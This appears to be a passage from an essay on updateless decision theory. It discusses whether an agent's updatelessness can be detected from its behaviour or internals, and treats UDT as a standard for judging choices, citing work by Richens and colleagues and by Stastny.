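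We couldn't use the theorem to determine whether an agent is updateless, even if it showed how the agent plans. In the environments that Richens and colleagues study, what happens next depends on the current state and the action, and no predictor responds to what the agent would have done elsewhere, so updating and policy selection lead to the same choices. An observer could therefore recover every probability in the environment without learning whether the agent would pay Omega.

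Researchers sometimes look for a model inside a neural network by altering what they take to be its beliefs and checking that its behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that using this consistency to prove that the network has a model risks being circular, because expecting it to adapt sensibly comes close to assuming the model. Their warning also applies to testing an agent by changing its prior. This is less of a problem with UDT1.1, since the programmer can point to the line of code that holds the prior. With a trained network, an engineer would first have to find the prior, and a failed test might mean only that they had changed the wrong thing.

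### UDT as a standard for judging choices

UDT can also be read as a standard for judging choices rather than a procedure for making them. On this reading, an action is right if it belongs to the policy that is best by the prior, however the agent came to do it. Utilitarians often make the same distinction. A parent who comforts a crying child may do the most good possible without calculating anything, and might do less good if they stopped to calculate.

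Stastny's definitions allow this reading, because they separate the maxim of updatelessness from any theory designed to satisfy it. The reading also suits agents with limited time. An agent deciding whether to take an umbrella would be foolish to compare all 2⁶⁴ policies for six yes-or-no facts when updating gives the same answer almost at once. An agent that updated in such cases and compared policies only when it suspected a predictor would often fail the computational standard, but its choices could still match what UDT recommends. A UDT1.1 program that ran out of time halfway through its search would be updateless in the computational sense but might choose badly.

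By this standard, the copied table chooses perfectly, but it need not be an updateless agent, just as the parent need not be a utilitarian. "Updateless" is therefore most useful for agents that use a prior to compare policies, and "UDT-like" for choices that match UDT's, stated along with the problems in which they match. Behaviourists can describe everything they care about using "UDT-like", and engineers who may need to correct an agent later can ask whether it is updateless.

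But a standard needs a prior, just as a procedure does. Stastny remarks that UDT has many free parameters and that we don't know how to set them. When the agent is UDT1.1, a judge can at least use the prior in its program. The table has no prior, so the judge has to supply one. The judge will approve of the entry "pay" if they give heads a probability of 1/2, but will call it a mistake if they give heads 1/200.
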